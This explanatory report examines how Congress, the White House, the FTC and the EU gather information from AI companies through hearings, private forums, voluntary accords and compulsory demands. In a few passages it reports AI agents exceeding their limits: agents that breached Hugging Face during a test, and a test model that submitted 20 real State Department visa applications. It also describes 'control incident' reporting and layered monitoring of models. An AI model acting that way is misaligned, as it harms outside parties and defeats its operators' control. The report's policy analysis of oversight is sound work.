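The best-known testimony on AI fits that description fairly well. On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, who then chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, opened the first of a series of hearings intended to "write the rules of AI". He began by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches.

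Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University well known for challenging claims about AI. In the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal told Altman that the senators had wanted him there because he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise".

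Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had also set out much of what he wanted before Altman testified. He thought companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and pay for the harm they cause. He was willing to restrict or ban the most dangerous uses. Altman then encouraged Congress to oversee the industry and said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023).

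The two company witnesses disagreed about how to regulate AI, so senators did not hear a single industry position. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. In her prepared remarks, she disagreed with proposals from both Altman and Marcus, according to PBS's *Watch live*. At least four senators from both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

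Some senators gave their own accounts of AI. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, offered three hypotheses, quoted in HealthExec's *Heard on Capitol Hill*: many members of Congress do not understand AI, they might rush to regulate it in a harmful way anyway, and a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. The first two would have suited a company that wanted Congress to go slowly, but companies were unlikely to promote the third.

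Altman's tone was different at a Senate hearing in 2025, when Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called standards a "code word for regulation". Altman suggested that the industry could work out the right standards and guardrails itself, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His position had moved in the same direction as the Senate's politics, and a chief executive who needs something from a committee has an incentive to find out beforehand what its chair wants to hear. Part of the influence may therefore run from legislators to witnesses, though Altman may also have changed his mind for good reasons.

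### Leach's study of six hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that senators adopt the industry's account of AI. Rachel Leach studied all six hearings in Blumenthal's series on the oversight of AI, which took place in 2023 and 2024 and included about 15 hours of testimony. She chose early hearings because she agrees with the political theorist Langdon Winner that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when it is new.

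Leach first listed every witness's affiliation and category, such as the technology industry, academia or the media. She then worked through the testimony statement by statement, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes. As she went, she wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that came up, looking especially for those that relied on old ideas of technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest.

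She found three:

1. AI will bring tremendous benefits. Leach argues that this makes any present harm seem worth it.
2. AI is inevitable, so trying to slow or limit it is pointless.
3. American companies are building AI that carries American values, and heavy regulation would help China. Leach calls this AI nationalism.

She claims that senators repeat what companies say but drop the qualifications. Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing, Blumenthal gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating that caveat.

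That example partly holds up. In his opening statement at the first hearing, Blumenthal had called a cure for cancer one of AI's "promises", so he did become less careful between May and the second session. But he said this before Altman testified, so he did not get the idea from Altman's testimony. His later remark also included the words "we haven't really talked about them much". If the hearing had spent little time on benefits, the remark is odd evidence that talk of benefits dominated it.

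Leach's quotation from Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, also comes from an opening statement and leaves out more. She quotes him calling AI's potential "enormous" and listing what it might do, and stops at "The list goes on and on." In his next sentence, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he called the danger "profound, as well". Blumenthal's own opening had listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud as harms that people had already seen, and he called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare". Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), a commentary published the day after the hearing, gives nearly the opposite account of the session.

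The order of the quotations also casts doubt on the idea that senators learned these views from the witnesses. The table pairs a company witness with a senator for each of the three understandings, using examples from Leach.

| Understanding | Company witness | Senator |
|---|---|---|
| Great benefits | Altman, hearing 1: future tools could help cure cancer | Blumenthal, hearing 2: curing cancer is among AI's productive uses |
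| Inevitability | William Dally of Nvidia, hearing 3: the genie is "already out of the bottle" | Cory Booker, hearing 1: there is "no way to put this genie in the bottle" |
| AI nationalism | Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, hearing 5: warns against adopting China's state-driven approach | Chris Coons, hearing 1: fears that Chinese AI will reinforce Communist Party values |

In the second and third rows, the senator spoke first. Leach writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives had laid it out, but her quotations from Altman and Montgomery at the first hearing are about protecting innovation, and neither mentions China. She also attributes a remark by Dally about preserving the American lead to the first hearing, though her appendix lists him as testifying at the third.

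Booker and Coons could still have picked up these ideas from companies earlier, through the press or in private. But the quotations can't show that testimony spread the ideas, and the genie is a stock metaphor that two people can easily use independently.

Leach doesn't report how often each understanding came up, how many senators expressed it, or whether a second person coded the same passages and reached the same themes. Someone looking for statements about harm could probably find enough for a paper in the same 15 hours. This kind of close reading is good at showing what an idea sounds like and what it leaves out, but poor at showing how common the idea is.

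### How many of the witnesses were from industry?

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her figures are inconsistent. She states in the methods section that 21 people testified. She later writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants" and refers to the appendix, which lists 21 names.

Eight of the 21 are labelled only "Tech Industry". Three more have that label and another: Marcus, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google. Two others have it as a former affiliation. Industry's share is 38% if only the first eight count, 52% if the next three are included, and 62% if the last two are as well.

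Leach does not explain the figure of ten. The first five hearings had ten industry witnesses if Marcus and Bengio count as industry, but they had 17 witnesses in total, not 16. Perhaps she wrote the sentence before adding the sixth hearing and did not update it. On the strictest count, the series had about the same share of industry witnesses as AI hearings in general in 2025.

The industry label also covers people with very different interests. Marcus has founded companies, but senators heard from him as a critic. Bengio had signed a 2023 public letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. Three of the eight witnesses with only the industry label ran small synthetic-media companies and testified about election deepfakes. Only two witnesses in the series, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies that were clearly frontier AI developers, though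 Brad Smith came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time. The last hearing alone had three witnesses who had left frontier developers or their boards.

Former employees of AI companies are hard to classify when witnesses are counted by employer. They know things that outsiders don't, and they may be more willing than current employees to say them. But they learned about AI inside the same few companies, so they may share many of those companies' assumptions about how powerful it will become. A senator who accepts a former OpenAI employee's forecast of extremely capable AI is relying on an account that began in the industry, even if the company would have preferred that the witness not testify.

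### From a seat to influence

Taking part in a hearing is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. OpenAI shaped much of the evidence at the "Rogue AI" hearing without sending anyone. The printed record of the May 2023 hearing runs to more than 1,400 pages, and a single report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, takes up over 1,200 of them. The spoken session fills fewer than 60, but more senators probably remember Altman's testimony than the report.

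Some evidence on privacy, an older policy subject, is stronger than anything yet available for AI. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives appeared at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 and each time presented privacy as a matter of users' choice and control. Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission's guidance often deferred to the industry's own practices. His work covers more hearings and links the companies' language to official documents outside the hearing room. But the regulators might have reached the same view without the hearings, since choice and consent are familiar ideas in American law.

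Legislators also have concerns about AI that they could form without hearing from a company. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable on AI in April 2026. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive government data. Another asked whether it should be illegal to use AI to put a real person's likeness into pornography, and a third feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. These concerns are too varied to look like repetition of a single account. However, members may speak differently at a roundtable than at a hearing, and a legislator can distrust AI while accepting a company's view of what the government can do about it.

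A better test would compare what each legislator said about AI before and after a hearing. It would include similar legislators who did not attend, since news coverage could also have changed what legislators said. It would also look for claims specific enough to trace, such as an unusual statistic or a particular definition, because a legislator could have heard "AI could cure cancer" anywhere. Public transcripts make this test feasible for hearings, but private meetings have no such record.

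## Private meetings and voluntary commitments

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, decided that committee hearings were not enough to teach senators about AI. Hearings revolve around senators' questions, but Schumer wanted private meetings where experts would talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as VentureBeat quoted him.

American officials now regularly meet in private with AI companies. Some of these meetings have ended in voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies make to a government and that no law enforces.

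### Why officials and companies meet in private

The usual argument for a closed meeting is that people speak more freely. A senator can ask a basic question without looking uninformed in public. A company can describe an unreleased model, or a security flaw it hasn't fixed, without revealing it to competitors and hackers. In *2023's most pleasant surprise*, Lazzaro (2023) interviewed Mike Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso, who had attended one of Schumer's sessions. Capps thought privacy kept the discussion focused because nobody was trying to create a moment for television.

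Private meetings are also quick to arrange. In July 2026, six days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner confirmed that Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were due to meet him that week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Warner, a Democrat, had no power to call a hearing, and the public hearing on the breach was still two months away.

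Warner's spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda. This secrecy is the main drawback of such meetings for people outside the room. They can't check what the company told the senator or compare it with what the company said elsewhere, and critics can't correct mistakes. Officials also decide whom to see and tend to favour people they already want to meet, so the head of OpenAI can get an appointment within a week more easily than most of the company's critics can.

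### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer organised the forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They had already arranged briefings for senators that summer, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate.

Nine forums followed between September and December 2023. The table uses the guest lists in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), and its total of 165 guests matches Lazzaro's figure.

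| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending, hiring and health care | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy; privacy and liability (two sessions) | 34 in total |
| 29 November | Transparency, copyright and other intellectual property | 19 |
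| 6 December | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

The first forum was by far the most famous, and its guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Altman, Huang and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Miller estimates that about 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies. The others included three union leaders, the heads of two civil rights groups and Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to audit algorithms, so Lazzaro is wrong to write that the guests were all powerful technology executives.

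The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group lists 31 people for that day instead of 22. The extra nine all came from organisations that already had someone on the list. Seddiq reported beforehand, in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, that some executives planned to leave at lunch and send a colleague to the afternoon session, so most of the nine were probably deputies.

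More than 60 senators attended Schumer's AI summit, but only the four hosts could question the guests, according to Axios (2023). NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit* reported that the other senators could submit written questions.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, objected to both the secrecy and the ban on questions. She told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress, they could do it in public. She said the Senate already had a way to hear from companies and hold them accountable: "It's called a hearing." Senators could ask hard questions there, she said.

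The day before the forum, Warren called for an investigation into claims that Musk had limited the Ukrainian military's access to his Starlink satellite service. Both attended the forum, but she had no chance to question him about the claims, according to Michigan Public (2023). Josh Hawley stayed away and told reporters outside the room that "tech moguls" should not dictate legislation, Communications Daily (2023) reported.

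The organisers mostly defended the guest list. Young challenged the critics to name someone who should have been invited and wasn't. Rounds said the guests competed with one another and held different views. Schumer said it was necessary to hear from experts on a highly technical subject, according to Fortune (2023). Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who rarely agree, both told the Washington Examiner they saw no problem with executives advising senators.

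Rounds was right that the guests disagreed. Musk and Zuckerberg had very different opinions about how dangerous AI is. But rival companies can share an interest, such as avoiding liability, and inviting guests with different views is no substitute for letting senators ask follow-up questions. The organisers had a practical reason for the rule. If 60 senators had each taken five minutes for questions, as at a hearing, they would have filled five of the six hours.

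Even so, the rule removed much of the benefit of meeting in private. *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, an assessment by the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, noted that prepared remarks from chief executives are of limited use if the aim is to let lawmakers ask questions without fear of looking uninformed.

The day before the forum, Senator Richard Blumenthal held a public hearing on AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was one of the witnesses, and Blumenthal had met him privately beforehand. This seems a sensible use of a private meeting, because a senator who has already learned the basics can ask better questions in public, where the answers go on the record.

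### Who came to the later sessions

Schumer said after the first forum that later ones could be open to the public (Axios, 2023), but all nine were private. The guests became more varied, however. Five of the 15 people at the workforce forum represented unions. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the forum on high-impact uses, was glad to see more diverse voices than at the first.

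By then most senators had stopped coming, and far fewer heard the nurses' union or the fair housing advocates than had heard Musk and Zuckerberg. Apart from the hosts, Miller lists two senators who attended at least part of the session on doomsday scenarios and five for the one on national security. But Capps said he saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes at his session, and staff do much of the work of drafting bills.

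The session on doomsday scenarios shows what is lost without a transcript. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests at most 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller afterwards that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter.

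If true, this was one of the most revealing moments of the series. But Miller reports only Russell's account of the pattern, and Russell strongly believes that the risk is serious. Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, and OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, who led its work on preparing for severe risks. Miller doesn't give either man's number. A hearing would have recorded who gave each answer, and people could still quote those answers to the companies today.

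Miller considered the national security session the least balanced. Two of the 21 guests came from civil liberties groups and one from a union, while most of the rest came from technology and defence companies or had close ties to them. Schumer began by asking Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, a few questions about developing AI for defence and intelligence. Most of the technology representatives asked for more government money. Matthew Biggs, the union president, said he had objected when others urged the government to "make big bets on AI", because nobody was sure what the billions would buy.

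### The 2024 roadmap

In May 2024 the four hosts published a policy roadmap based on the forums. Its best-known recommendation was that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation.

That number had come up at the first forum. Schumer told reporters straight afterwards that one person in the room, whom he didn't name, had said the country needed $32 billion for "transformational innovation", according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. The roadmap credits the figure to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that finished its work in 2021. Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, was at the forum.

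So Schmidt is the obvious guess, but it can't be confirmed without a transcript. It is also unclear how much the forum mattered, since the figure had been in a public report for two years and the hosts could have found it there. The forum may have led four senators to take the figure seriously, or helped them justify a number they already liked.

The roadmap is much more definite about spending than about rules. It lists agencies that should get money and endorses particular bills, including one to give researchers around the country access to computing power and data. On the risks of advanced AI, it encourages companies to test their systems carefully and not to release any that fail industry standards. It encourages committees to:

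- consider rules that depend on what an AI system is capable of;
- work out when the government should require testing before release;
- consider whether the law on liability for harm needs to be clearer;
- define artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, and estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be.

Almost everything in the roadmap is a request to other senators, but it firmly supports a comprehensive federal privacy law, which Congress had already been debating for years.

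One explanation for the imbalance is that companies had the most prominent seats and had asked for money. Another is that the four hosts, who came from both parties, were looking for points they all agreed on, and senators generally find it easier to agree on research funding than on regulation. The hosts had also always intended to leave the legislation to committees. In December 2023 Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

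The forums helped some committees. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the forums were speeding up her committee's work because so many important people were contributing at once. She also said she didn't understand why the first forum was closed.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

While the Senate was gathering information, the Biden administration asked AI companies to make voluntary commitments, with no penalty for breaking them. Seven companies agreed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, protect their models from theft, share information about risks and help users recognise AI-generated content. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists eight more that made similar promises on 12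 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

Schumer argued against relying on such promises the next day, after his first forum, which the heads of several companies that had signed attended. He said some companies would not go along and would drag the others down to the "lowest common denominator".

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, each promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The group included most of the leading American developers, as well as firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, among them Zhipu AI of China. In its framework, each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and it would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold. Again, there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

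President Trump returned to the idea on 2 June 2026, when he signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Newsday reported that he had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The previous draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

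The administration kept the details of the arrangement confidential. In a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) says that officials reviewed the arrangement with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, and that the threshold for deciding which models it covers is classified. The post is weak evidence for the meetings, but the secrecy is better supported, because on 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump in a letter to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

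There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, such as the details of how a model could help someone build a weapon. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing what the companies have agreed to do.

The White House accord of 29 September was public, but Trump signed it after a private lunch with technology executives and other guests, including House Speaker Mike Johnson. House Democrats had asked Johnson for open hearings in August.

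Six executives signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who signed for the company instead of Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

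The accord describes four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes making sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
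3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

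| Commitment | Companies | Main promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7 in July, 8 more in September | Test before release, protect models from theft, help users recognise AI content | Published test results and labels, but hardly anything about internal security |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 | Publish a framework and stop if risks become intolerable | Whether the framework exists; not easily whether the company follows it |
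| June 2026 order | Any developer that agrees | Give the government access up to a month before release | Very little while the terms are confidential |
| White House, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Whether a company names an auditor and a committee, if it announces them |

None of these commitments has its own enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would need a specific promise and evidence that the company broke it. A one- or two-page text that six rival companies all agreed to sign is unlikely to be specific enough.

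The third layer is still the most useful part of the 2026 accord, because an outside auditor might find something the company missed or preferred not to mention. But the auditor's report goes to the company's own board. Unless the company publishes it, the public will depend on the company's account, much as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Trump also suggested a committee to oversee the industry, though it was unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

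Voluntary commitments have some value because a government can get one in weeks, while a statute could take years or never pass, and because critics can hold a company to a published promise. The Seoul commitments make this easier than the others do because they had a deadline and required a document that anyone could look for.

### Lobbying

Most private contact between companies and Congress is routine lobbying. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Tanglis and O’Grady work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

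The search covered the disclosures that lobbyists must file with the House and looked for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. It is broad enough to include a hospital association that mentioned AI once in a year spent mainly on insurance payments, but it misses a lobbyist who worked on data centres and wrote only "energy infrastructure".

| Client | AI lobbyists in 2025 |
|---|---|
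| US Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Intuit | 51 |
| Amazon | 48 |
| Google | 45 |
| Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) | 43 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 42 |
| Nvidia | 28 |

The number of lobbyists a company has is a poor guide to its access. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't among the 31 clients that Tanglis and O'Grady list as having the most lobbyists, all of which had at least 28. OpenAI had fewer than the tax software company Intuit, yet Altman was a guest at the first Insight Forum and was due in Warner's office within days of the breach.

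Many clients share lobbyists, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Of 6,110 pairings in 2025, 82% involved a company or a corporate trade group. Stanford HAI found that 37% of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI that year came from industry. The two figures measure different things, and the lobbying total includes retailers, drug companies and banks. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that companies' critics get a much larger share of the time at hearings than in private lobbying, despite complaints about witness lists.

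Tanglis and O'Grady's data can't show that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", as they conclude. Companies also lobby more when Congress starts to consider bills that would affect them, so the growth could be partly a response to the threat of regulation. Some of these lobbyists presumably wanted government contracts or permits for data centres, and companies that lobby on the same bill may want opposite things. To show that lobbying stopped a bill, someone would have to follow that bill and find out who asked for what.

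Lobbying disclosures list the lobbyist, the client and the general subject, but not what anyone said. They also leave out many of the most important conversations. Federal law generally doesn't count people as lobbyists unless they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who visits a few senators a year doesn't have to register. The disclosures also omit political donations, which donors and campaigns report separately to the Federal Election Commission. A company with few lobbyists may still have executives who donate a great deal.

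## Regulators and auditors that demand records or run tests

When House Democrats asked OpenAI in August 2026 for its logs of the Hugging Face breach, the company answered with material it had already published. A regulator, by contrast, can demand records and ask a court to enforce the demand, and a government auditor can test a product without telling its maker. Frontier AI developers faced both in 2026. Records and tests can provide evidence that a witness would not volunteer at a hearing, but the public may see little of it.

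### How a civil investigative demand works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses civil investigative demands to investigate possible breaches of the laws it enforces. The commissioners first pass a resolution that lets staff use compulsory powers on a subject, and a commissioner then signs each demand. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law that may apply. Agency staff take any required testimony under oath and in private.

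A company that objects to an FTC demand must first discuss it with the agency's staff, who can narrow a question or extend a deadline. Many disputes end at this stage. Otherwise, the company normally has 20 days from receiving the demand to petition the commissioners. If the dispute reaches federal court, judges mostly enforce the demand if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the judge.

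Because these investigations are confidential, the public can't get the records even through a freedom of information request. But the FTC publishes petitions to cancel a demand and its rulings on them, after removing confidential details. Fighting a demand therefore draws attention to the investigation, which gives companies a reason to negotiate quietly instead.

Congress has better access to these records than the public does. The confidentiality rules do not stop the FTC from giving them to a congressional committee, though it must notify the company. From January 2027, a Democratic committee chair could ask the FTC for the records OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over, without subpoenaing either company. The FTC can also share records with state law enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential.

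### The demands of October 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day of the "Rogue AI" hearing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials to the list and says the FTC plans to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other companies later. Most of these details come from one unnamed person who spoke to Axios. The FTC confirmed little beyond the demands and their general purpose.

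CBS News also wrote that the FTC could compel the companies to testify before Congress. That appears to be a mistake, because testimony under a civil investigative demand goes to the FTC.

The FTC relies mainly on the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told a panel in October that a case over an AI agent would target the company's own conduct rather than the model, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*.

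An unfairness case over the Hugging Face breach could be awkward because the most obvious victim was another technology company. A false claim about safeguards might be easier to prove, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has a broader view of liability. In September he suggested that developers should pay for any harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a hack (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

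The FTC had already used its compulsory powers on AI developers at least three times:

| Date | Companies | Instrument | Subject | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Civil investigative demand | Security of personal data; false statements about real people | *The Washington Post* obtained the demand |
| January 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Study orders | Investments and partnerships | The FTC announced it |
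| September 2025 | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI | Study orders | Companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers | The FTC announced it |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Civil investigative demands | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy | Axios reported it, and the FTC confirmed it |

The FTC issues study orders under a separate power, which lets it collect information about an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. When Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, opened the 2024 study, she asked whether big investors could "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). A year later, an FTC staff report described how the deals gave investors rights to a share of revenue and some say in the AI companies' decisions.

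In its 2025 study, the FTC asked companies how they test chatbots for harm to young users, how they monitor that harm after release and how they make money from keeping people talking. Study orders are less threatening than civil investigative demands but more likely to inform the public, because the FTC generally intends to publish what it learns. The 2023 demand to OpenAI was about 20 pages long, and the public knows its questions only because it was leaked.

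### The states' lawsuit

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and many can issue demands much like the FTC's. A group of them sued OpenAI in the same week as the FTC's demands, alleging that it broke those laws. Engadget counted eight states in the group, and others counted nine. According to The News International, the suit concerns risks from ChatGPT to young people's safety and mental health, so it overlaps more with the FTC's 2025 study than with the investigation of rogue agents.

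A lawsuit usually makes more public than an investigation. The complaint is a public document, though parts may be blacked out, and each side can demand records and testimony from the other. Judges often let a company keep those records confidential at first, but some become public later as exhibits or at trial. If OpenAI settles early, most will stay private. Until any are released, the public has the evidence the states selected to make OpenAI look bad.

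### Requests from the European Commission

European law sets out in advance much of what companies must record. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep records of how they trained and tested them. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request the required documents and any other information it needs to check whether a company is complying. It has to state the purpose and deadline of each request, and warn of fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can have independent experts evaluate the model, and can require access to it, including its source code.

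The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine itself, and the company can then challenge it in the EU's courts. The FTC, by contrast, has to win a court order before a company that refuses its demand faces any penalty.

The European power has limits too. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's duties also mainly concern models that companies offer in the EU, so it is less clear how much the Commission could demand about an internal test of an unreleased model, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Because the Commission has to protect trade secrets, the European public may not see companies' answers either.

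### Incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force

US President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 9 October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the group's statement called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement.

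Anthropic had told the State Department the day before that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

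At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. It also warned companies, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity published voluntary guidance on what to record and report.

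The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromising the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. An attack in which an outsider tricks the model doesn't count, since the model is then following someone's instructions. The agencies also want companies to report near misses. They ask companies to keep logs that reveal any tampering, and to find the cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Casar and his colleagues wanted similar information from OpenAI, but under the guidance companies would send it to federal agencies, not to Congress or the public.

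Companies probably have no legal duty to report. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, says that no federal law or regulation requires them to tell the government about safety incidents, and notes that the Force is not a regulator. A company that ignored the Force would still risk angering officials who buy AI systems and enforce other laws, so the demand could work even without a statute.

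At a closed meeting on 12 November, the Force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents over the next 12 months, as an incentive to report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg.

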